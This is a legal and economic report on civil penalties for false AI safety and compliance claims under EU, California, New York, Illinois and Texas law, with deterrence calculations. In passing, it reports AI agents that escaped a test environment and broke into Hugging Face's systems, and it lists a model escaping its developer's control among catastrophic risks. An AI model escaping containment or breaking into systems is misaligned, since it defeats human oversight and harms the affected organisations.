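# Civil penalties and the cost of independent testing in enforcing AI developers' compliance claims

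## What is a compliance claim, and who can punish a false one?

A compliance claim is a statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that a model, or the developer's own conduct, meets a legal duty or a commitment the developer has published. A typical claim, made in the document that accompanies a new model, is that the developer's staff tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon and found it below the threshold at which the developer's safety policy calls for stronger protections. Developers first published such statements voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made many of them compulsory, and public authorities there can seek or impose financial penalties for breaches.

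Suppose the claim about biological weapons is wrong. An outside expert repeats the test with more persistent questioning and finds that the model gives far more help than the developer reported. An authority must then decide whether the finding shows that the developer broke a rule and, if so, what sanction to seek. The developer retrains the model or adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The model on sale now differs from the one described in the original document, so the developer tests again and publishes a new claim, which may also be wrong. This process can fail if nobody outside the company has enough access to repeat the test, or if the developer changes the model without updating the claim.

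### Models, systems and size thresholds

The claim about biological weapons concerns a model, meaning the trained network itself. EU law separates models from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. A chatbot and a program that ranks job applicants are both systems, and either may be built on a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve many products. The separation starts with the scope of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models separately ("provider" is the Act's usual word for the developer).

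All providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents. The EU distinguishes these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

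The American states set the compute threshold ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same numbers. Fine argues that a business that only builds a product on someone else's model is very unlikely to fall under the California law, because it is not training a model.

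California forbids every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's civil penalty applies only to large developers, meaning those that meet the revenue test. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit. A company with a frontier-scale model and modest revenue could therefore break California's law by publishing a false claim about biological weapons and face no civil penalty under it. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes.

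### Four kinds of claim

The example about biological weapons is a statement of fact in a transparency report. California requires every frontier developer to publish such a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It may put all this in the longer system card or model card that developers already publish. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would also require the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify the claims more easily.

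These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, so a model that recites a textbook is not evidence against the developer's claim.

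California bans "materially false or misleading" statements about such risks, with an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception doesn't protect a developer that sincerely believed the result of a careless test, but it probably protects one that ran a sound test and still missed something. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same ban and exception.

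In a frontier AI framework, a large frontier developer describes how it sets its danger thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures the model against theft, among other matters. The developer must then do what it promised in the framework, and failing to do so is itself a violation. If a framework commits the company to a biological test before every major release, and a team skips the test to meet a deadline, the company has broken the law even if it never published a false statement. The good-faith exception does not apply, because it covers only statements.

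On paper this makes a broken promise easier to punish than a false fact. But the developer writes the promise, and a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate" contains few commitments it could break. The developer may also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. New York's drafters seem to have noticed the problem of vague wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. No court has yet ruled on how much the difference matters.

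In the EU a developer can make a different sort of claim, that it adheres to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Act lets a provider rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has formal technical standards, and a provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. Adherence is therefore a claim about how the developer complies. The binding duties remain those in the Act, so a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance, but the authority still has to establish a breach of the Act itself. (The EU has a separate code on marking AI-generated content, which Help Net Security describes. Signing that one proves nothing about biological weapons.)

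The Code's safety chapter and the state laws overlap heavily. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including that chapter and six state bills, and found the same core in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. One well-run biological test could support claims under both the Code and the state laws. The EU list of risks is longer, though, and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the three state laws don't require developers to assess.

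Before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, such as a program that ranks job applicants, it must carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Legislators wrote those requirements, which cover training data, technical documentation and monitoring, among other things, so the company cannot weaken them the way a developer can weaken its own frontier AI framework. These declarations are still mostly in the future, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

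### Why legislators chose civil penalties

A civil penalty is a sum of money that a company pays for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. EU law calls it an administrative fine. It has advantages over the alternatives for the false claim about biological weapons, because it requires only a breach, not proof that anyone was harmed. For a criminal penalty, a prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually a guilty state of mind too, which would be difficult in a company where one team ran the test, another wrote the summary and a third approved the release. Damages compensate people for harm, and the false claim may not have harmed anyone yet. An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, might get the document corrected, but it takes no money from a developer that has already profited from the release.

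Politics also favored modest laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The laws that passed also limit who may sue. New York and Illinois state expressly that their acts create no private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. This spares developers many private lawsuits over the wording of their reports, but it also means that if the one public office responsible lacks the staff or the will to bring a case, nobody else can bring it under the act.

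Some other remedies remain. In California, employees who work on safety risks can sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and the court can grant an injunction and award legal fees. All three acts also leave other law in place, so state attorneys general can still use the laws under which they pursued AI companies before these statutes existed. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* gives an example from Texas, where the Attorney General used an ordinary consumer protection law in 2024 to investigate a healthcare company over allegedly deceptive statements about its generative AI product. Florida's Attorney General opened a criminal investigation concerning AI in April 2026, but such criminal investigations remain unusual.

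Legislators could also use compliance claims to reduce a developer's liability. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it meets conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. The accuracy of what the developer publishes would then matter even more, because publishing would help protect it from paying damages.

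### The enforcers

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the claim about biological weapons. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to examine general-purpose models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The California and New York acts, by contrast, let the attorney general sue for money but give no express power to make a developer change its model.

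National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that each member state appoints to check products on sale, supervise most other AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a share of that work. The Office alone now supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a rival's chatbot built on the same model. As exceptions to the Office's role, national authorities still supervise regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and AI in policing, border control, finance and the courts, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the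 Slovenian regulator. They will therefore probably handle many of the conformity declarations once the high-risk rules apply.

In the United States the main enforcers are the state attorneys general. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Until then, California's Attorney General is the only one of the three who can seek a penalty under a frontier AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also gives that state's Attorney General the exclusive power to seek penalties under its law. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, among other laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement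 Unit* (2026). The office was still recruiting lawyers for the unit later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

New York has a second body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT registers large frontier developers and receives their incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use. It can penalise developers only for failing to register, giving false information in the registration statement or not paying their share of the office's costs. The registration statement covers details such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so DIGIT cannot penalise a false claim about biological weapons in a transparency report. Illinois similarly divides the work between its Attorney General and its emergency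 management agency.

In New York, DIGIT sees most of the confidential evidence, but the Attorney General is the one who can sue over a false safety claim. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT only to consider passing reports to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". Enforcement will depend heavily on whether DIGIT has staff who can recognise a doubtful claim. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, with more staff to follow.

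## How large are the civil penalties, and how are the tiers drawn?

New York's Attorney General will be able to seek at most $1 million for a first false statement about biological weapons. If the same episode also broke the AI Act, the AI Office could fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

The amounts differ so much partly because legislators based them on different factors. Most of the laws have penalty tiers, each with a maximum penalty for a certain kind of violation or violator. In one law the tier depends on which rule the developer broke, in another on whether it has broken the rules before, and in a third on how many days the breach lasts. Nearly all the amounts are maximums, so a court or regulator may impose far less.

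### Gravity: fines for AI systems in the EU

Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems, sets three tiers of fines according to the rule broken. The highest tier, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is for practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. Most other breaches, including a provider's failure to meet the requirements for a high-risk system, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. This second tier also applies to notified bodies, the private organisations that EU states authorise to check products, if they neglect their own duties. The lowest tier, up to €7.5 million or 1%, is for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body.

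A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants could commit breaches in two tiers. It commits a second-tier breach if it wrongly declares that the program meets the requirements, and a third-tier breach if it then sends an inspector doctored test results. The maximum fine for sending the doctored results is lower than the maximum for the breach they hide. The authority can correct for this when it sets the main fine, because the company's cooperation is one of the factors it must weigh. Those factors also include the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the company's size, whether it acted intentionally, and what it did to limit the harm.

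For most companies the ceiling is the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million in the first two tiers and €750 million in the third, so the fixed sums don't matter for the largest developers. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces at most €600,000 in the second tier, instead of the €15 million that the ordinary rule would allow.

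### A separate ceiling for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a separate penalty for providers of general-purpose models, capped at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaking the Act's rules on models, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation.

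All four violations carry the same maximum fine, so misleading the Commission about a model can cost three times as large a share of turnover as misleading an authority about a system. Article 101 has no separate penalty for a false statement in a public model card, such as the false claim about biological weapons. But the Commission can ask the developer for its test results, and if the developer repeats the false claim in its answer, the Commission can fine it for that answer alone.

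The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that tested carefully but missed something should therefore avoid a fine, much as it would under the good-faith exception in the state laws. But the EU condition is broader, because it covers every kind of breach.

Article 101 does not limit small firms' fines to the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million that develops a general-purpose model faces a ceiling of €15 million, three quarters of that turnover. Its only protection is the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

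When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice will presumably lower it, but the Commission could also treat a broken commitment as a sign of negligence. A provider that appeals also risks having the EU's Court of Justice increase the fine.

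**Can the Commission also charge by the day?** A periodic penalty payment accrues each day until a company obeys an order. Article 101 mentions such payments once, in the sentence on how to fix "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these cases, mentions them several times in its rules on time limits. However, the sentence in Article 101 that grants the Commission its power to penalise authorises only fines, and the passages in the implementing regulation's preamble that explain this power also refer only to fines. Neither text contains a daily rate, a cap, or a list of orders that the payments would enforce.

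Article 101 is better read as not allowing periodic payments. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation to settle procedure and can't use it to give itself a new kind of penalty. The stray references probably come from older EU laws on digital companies, such as the Digital Services Act, which provide for fines and daily payments in separate articles. If a model provider ignores an order, the Commission can still impose a further fine, because ignoring a requested measure is one of the four grounds for fines. That takes longer, since the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

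The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops, so a developer may not be able to avoid a fine by leaving a false safety claim in place for years. A request for information or for access to the model restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years in most cases.

### Repetition: the American frontier laws

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this cap does not rise for repeat violations. New York and Illinois both set the cap at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. Ten violations by one developer could bring total penalties of $10 million in California and $28 million in New York.

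The penalty clauses in both California and New York apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to follow its own frontier AI framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the New York State Senate text lists no other factor. A judge may well decide that skipping a biological test is worse than publishing a report a week late, but the clause does not require the judge to impose a larger penalty on a richer company or a smaller one on a company that confessed.

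New York's second tier also depends on the meaning of "subsequent", which the statute doesn't define. Suppose the Attorney General sues a developer for the first time, over three violations in the same year. The ceiling is $7 million if a subsequent violation is any violation after the first, but probably $3 million if it is one that happened after a court had penalised the developer. Developers will argue for the second reading, under which the higher tier can't apply until the Attorney General has won a case.

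### Duration: penalties that grow by the day

New York already has one small daily penalty. A large frontier developer that fails to register with DIGIT, or to correct false information in its registration, owes $1,000 for each day the failure lasts, or $365,000 for a full year. DIGIT can levy the penalty itself after a hearing, along with any unpaid share of the office's costs.

The EU's daily payments are far larger, and they apply to AI systems. The Digital Omnibus added an article for systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a developer's chatbot built on its own model. Under this provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the Office can impose the Article 99 fines and charge periodic penalty payments. Its fines cover more violations than those of national authorities, because breaking any applicable provision of the Act can bring a second-tier fine, even if Article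 99 doesn't list that provision.

The Office can use the periodic payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer questions correctly, take corrective action, keep a binding commitment, or comply with a decision that it has broken the Act. The payments run from a date that the Office sets in its decision. If a chatbot breaks the rules for three months before anyone notices, its developer therefore owes no daily payments for those months, although the Office can still fine the developer for that period.

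The daily cap is badly worded. It allows 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year for each day. Read literally, the second half would let the Office charge 5% of a full year's turnover every day, so a company would owe its entire annual revenue after 20 days. That is incompatible with the requirement in the same sentence that the payments be proportionate. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. The Digital Services Act contains the same phrase, and elsewhere it clearly sets the cap at 5% of the daily average.

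The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a developer that refuses to correct its chatbot, but it must start another case to fine one that refuses to correct the underlying model. The claim about biological weapons concerns the model, so daily penalties, the stronger tool, are probably unavailable for it.

Some New York legislators want daily penalties for safety violations too. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill called RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the business news site PYMNTS. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could then cost up to $90 million.

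The bill would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. That would include some companies with a frontier-scale model but little revenue, which the present penalty clause doesn't cover. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, which would make it harder for the company to blame a false filing on confusion between teams.

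### Curability: Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bases the penalty on whether the company can fix the violation. The Attorney General must first send a written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the violation in that time and sends a written statement with evidence of the fix owes no penalty.

If the company doesn't cure the violation, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers incurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. Unlike the tiers in the frontier laws, these have minimums as well as maximums, so a judge who finds a violation can't reduce the penalty to a token sum.

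The written statement to the Attorney General is itself a kind of compliance claim. A company that violates it faces a penalty in the lowest tier, $10,000 to $12,000, which is very little for breaking a promise to law enforcement.

The Texas law wouldn't cover the false claim about biological weapons. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, but it doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks or test results. Its cure period would also work poorly for such claims, because a developer could publish a false result, profit from the release, and correct the document only when a notice arrived. But a cure period also gets many errors fixed without a lawsuit, which helps an office with few lawyers. The penalty clauses for safety claims in California and New York have no cure period, although their attorneys general can choose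 not to sue a developer that quickly corrects its error.

### What counts as one violation?

When a penalty ceiling applies "per violation", the maximum total depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological test before each major release. The team skips the test, and the transparency report states that it took place. The developer has failed to follow its framework and has made a false statement about doing so. The Attorney General might also argue that the report isn't compliant. That single decision could therefore count as one, two or three violations, with a maximum penalty of $1 million to $3 million in California.

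The number of violations can also grow if the developer repeats the false statement in a blog post and a filing, or copies it into the reports for three later versions of the model. An attorney general could argue that each day a false report stays online is a new violation. Over 90 days, that would turn California's $1 million penalty into $90 million.

The argument for daily penalties is weak in New York, because the same statute explicitly sets a daily penalty for registration failures. Legislators who wrote "for each day" in one section probably left it out of another deliberately. The sponsors of RAISE Act 2.0 seem to read the current law the same way, since they propose adding daily penalties to it.

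Counting by document or by audience is more plausible, and California courts have done it under the state's older consumer protection laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the trial judge had counted more than 240,000 violations, based largely on the number of marketing materials the company distributed. If a false safety claim also misleads customers, a generous count under these older laws could produce a far larger total than SB 53, despite their lower maximum per violation.

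The EU avoids most of this problem by capping fines at a percentage of turnover, but Article 101 leaves unclear whether two separate infringements share one 3% ceiling or each have their own.

### One developer, ninety days

The table shows the maximum penalty under each provision for a developer with $30 billion in turnover whose violation lasts 90 days, if the authority counts it as one violation. For Article 75c, the 90 days are days on which the developer disobeys an order. The Texas row assumes a breach of that state's own bans.

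| Provision | Calculation | Ceiling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (models) | 3% of turnover | $900 million | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 75c (systems), daily payments | 5% of average daily turnover, about $4.1 million, for 90 days | About $370 million, on top of any fine | Added to the Act by the Digital Omnibus in 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Flat amount | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
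| New York, RAISE Act | Flat amount | $1 million; $3 million if subsequent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Flat amount | $1 million; $3 million if subsequent | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million or $3 million a day | $90 million; $270 million if subsequent | Bill |
| Texas, AI governance act | Up to $40,000 a day | $3.6 million | In force since January 2026 |

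Article 99 has applied since August 2025, when the bans in its top tier were already in force. For this developer, the 7% ceiling would be $2.1 billion. The second tier will matter more once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

If a violation lasted a year, the ceiling under RAISE Act 2.0 would rise to $365 million, while the Article 101 ceiling would still be $900 million and California's would still be $1 million. For a violation that lasted one day, the ceiling would be $900 million in the EU and $1 million under either version of New York's law. The Commission must consider duration when it sets a fine, however, so a one-day violation should bring far less than the maximum. Whether any of these sums would change a developer's behavior also depends on what it gains from the violation and on its chance of being caught.

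### How the American penalties shrank

The first large proposal in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Under it, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a false claim that had not yet led to any of these would have carried no penalty under that clause.

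The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest penalty ceilings were about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recounts that Newsom feared the bill could stifle innovation. In his veto message, he also criticised the bill for singling out models by their cost and size, regardless of how they are used.

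SB 1047 inspired the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that the California formula gave for a model that cost $100 million to train. But the New York sums were fixed, so they would not have risen with training costs. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes a supporter who defended the bill as modest because it held developers to "even less than what they promised".

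Governor Kathy Hochul pressed the penalties "substantially downward" in the negotiations, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, which calls the final stakes modest. The negotiators cut both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, California's figure.

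Lawyers generally describe the cut as part of aligning the two states' laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties alongside the new revenue threshold, which New York copied from SB 53. Alignment is a good reason for shared definitions, because they let a developer write one framework for both states. It is a weaker reason for equal penalties, since a developer that obeys the law pays no penalty in either state.

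In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors listed the $3 million tier among the law's advantages over California's and described "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. Illinois then adopted the reduced New York figures in SB 315. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, which also requires yearly audits, on 6 July 2026.

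RAISE Act 2.0 would reverse the trend. Gounardes argues that the public "can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that every major frontier company had had incidents of its models doing things they weren't supposed to. He pointed to the AI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These are good arguments for closer oversight, but they don't show that $1 million a day is the right amount, and neither Gounardes nor Snyder seems to have explained publicly how the sponsors chose it.

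New York's current legislative session ends with the year, so unless the legislature passes the bill in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Congress could end all the state penalties by overriding the duties behind them, because federal law takes priority over conflicting state law (pre-emption). For example, if a federal act cancelled the duty to publish a transparency report, the state could no longer penalise a developer for failing to publish one.

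Congress has come close to blocking state AI regulation but has not done so. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication.

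None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The president can direct federal lawyers to sue by executive order, but a court would still have to strike the state law down. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI Act in a case that might have tested this, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

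Political pressure has had more effect so far. Utah's HB 286 would have imposed duties much like California's on large frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

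The most important bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Its section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might exempt existing laws, but developers would surely dispute that. The bill would not affect general laws, so state attorneys general could still sue under consumer protection statutes.

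Industry groups want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair concern about state AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to the frontier penalties, which reach only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

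His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in working out what the frontier laws cost.

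The November 2026 elections weakened the case for a complete override. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan is reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An outline she released on 19 November would make the federal rules a floor, overriding only state laws that protect people less. She has not released the full text, and the existing bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

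A federal floor would require someone to decide whether state or federal law protects people more. A state might demand faster incident reports than the federal act but impose smaller penalties for late ones. Unless Congress explains how to compare such laws, developers will ask courts to do it, probably the first time an attorney general seeks a large penalty. For now, no federal statute displaces the state penalties, and those in New York and Illinois will take effect as planned.

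## How large must a penalty be to deter?

A penalty deters a violation if the company expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. The company can't know in advance whether an authority will catch it, so deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when it is worth more to them than the best lawful use of their time and money. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. It probably fits a company better than a burglar, because a company can have its finance department estimate the gains and losses.

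### The gain-based rule

Let G be the developer's gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the probability that an authority detects the violation and makes the penalty stick. With probability p, the developer keeps its gain but pays the penalty, which leaves G − F. Otherwise it keeps the whole of G. Its expected profit is therefore

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

The violation doesn't pay if pF is greater than G, so the penalty must exceed G/p, the gain divided by the probability.

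Suppose the false claim about biological weapons lets a developer release its model a month early, because the true result would have obliged it to spend that month adding protections. If the extra month is worth $50 million and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the developer. Taking away only the $50 million when an authority catches the developer would not be enough, because the developer would still gain $45 million on average.

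California's $1 million cap is far too low to deter the violation in this case. At a 10% chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is $100,000, which a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in in under two minutes. Even if the Attorney General caught every false claim, the developer would pay $1 million each time and keep the other $49 million of its gain. Because the chance of a penalty can't exceed 100%, a capped penalty can't deter a violation that is worth more than the cap.

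| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain | Expected cost of a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than $50 million | $1 million |
| 50% | More than $100 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | More than $500 million | $100,000 |
| 5% | More than $1 billion | $50,000 |
| 1% | More than $5 billion | $10,000 |

The EU's $900 million ceiling on fines for models would be enough to deter the same developer if the chance of a penalty were above about 5.6% and the Commission always imposed the maximum. California would need to count more than 500 separate violations to achieve the same deterrence.

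These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance that an authority will catch a false safety claim. The gain from breaking the rules also varies widely. A $1 million penalty could deter a developer from skipping a test to save $50,000, because a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the saving. The American penalties may therefore deter late filings and skipped paperwork, where little money is at stake, but fail to influence decisions about when to release a flagship model.

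### Certainty or severity?

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. But catching more violators requires paying investigators and experts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can save money by cutting enforcement and raising fines to match. At the extreme, it would catch almost no violators and impose ruinous fines on those it did catch.

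The penalty needed to deter also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker reported that the number of crimes usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means that offenders prefer risk. A large company facing a modest fine is probably close to risk-neutral. Its managers may be much more cautious if they could lose their jobs in a scandal, or less cautious if they expect to leave before the case ends. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems excessive. They would resist imposing a $5 billion fine for one misleading paragraph, so increasing the penalty would make it less likely to be imposed.

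### Harm instead of gain

A different rule sets the penalty by the harm the violation causes. If the harm is H and the probability that the violation is penalized is p, the penalty should be H/p, so that the expected penalty equals H. A company will then commit the violation only when its gain is larger than the harm to everyone else.

A harm-based fine is the better rule when some violations are worth allowing. Suppose a developer is late with an incident report because its engineers are busy containing the incident. The delay does $20,000 of harm, but meeting the deadline would have cost $200,000. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, a harm-based fine is $200,000. The developer then expects to pay $20,000 for being late, so it sensibly contains the incident first. A gain-based fine of more than $2 million would make it stop that work to write the report.

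The gain-based rule suits violations that are never worthwhile, such as deliberately false safety claims. Customers may well benefit from getting a model a month early, but a developer that thinks its own safety framework is too strict can change it openly and explain why, instead of lying about a test.

A harm-based penalty for such a claim would also be very hard to calculate. If the claim adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 million. If it adds a 1 in 100 chance, the expected harm is $1 billion. No expert could confidently say which figure is closer. An authority can estimate the developer's gain more easily, from its sales forecasts and release schedule, but the fine still needs a wide margin. If the authority sets the fine at $510 million and the true gain was $60 million instead of $50 million, the violation would be profitable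 again.

### Limits on very large penalties

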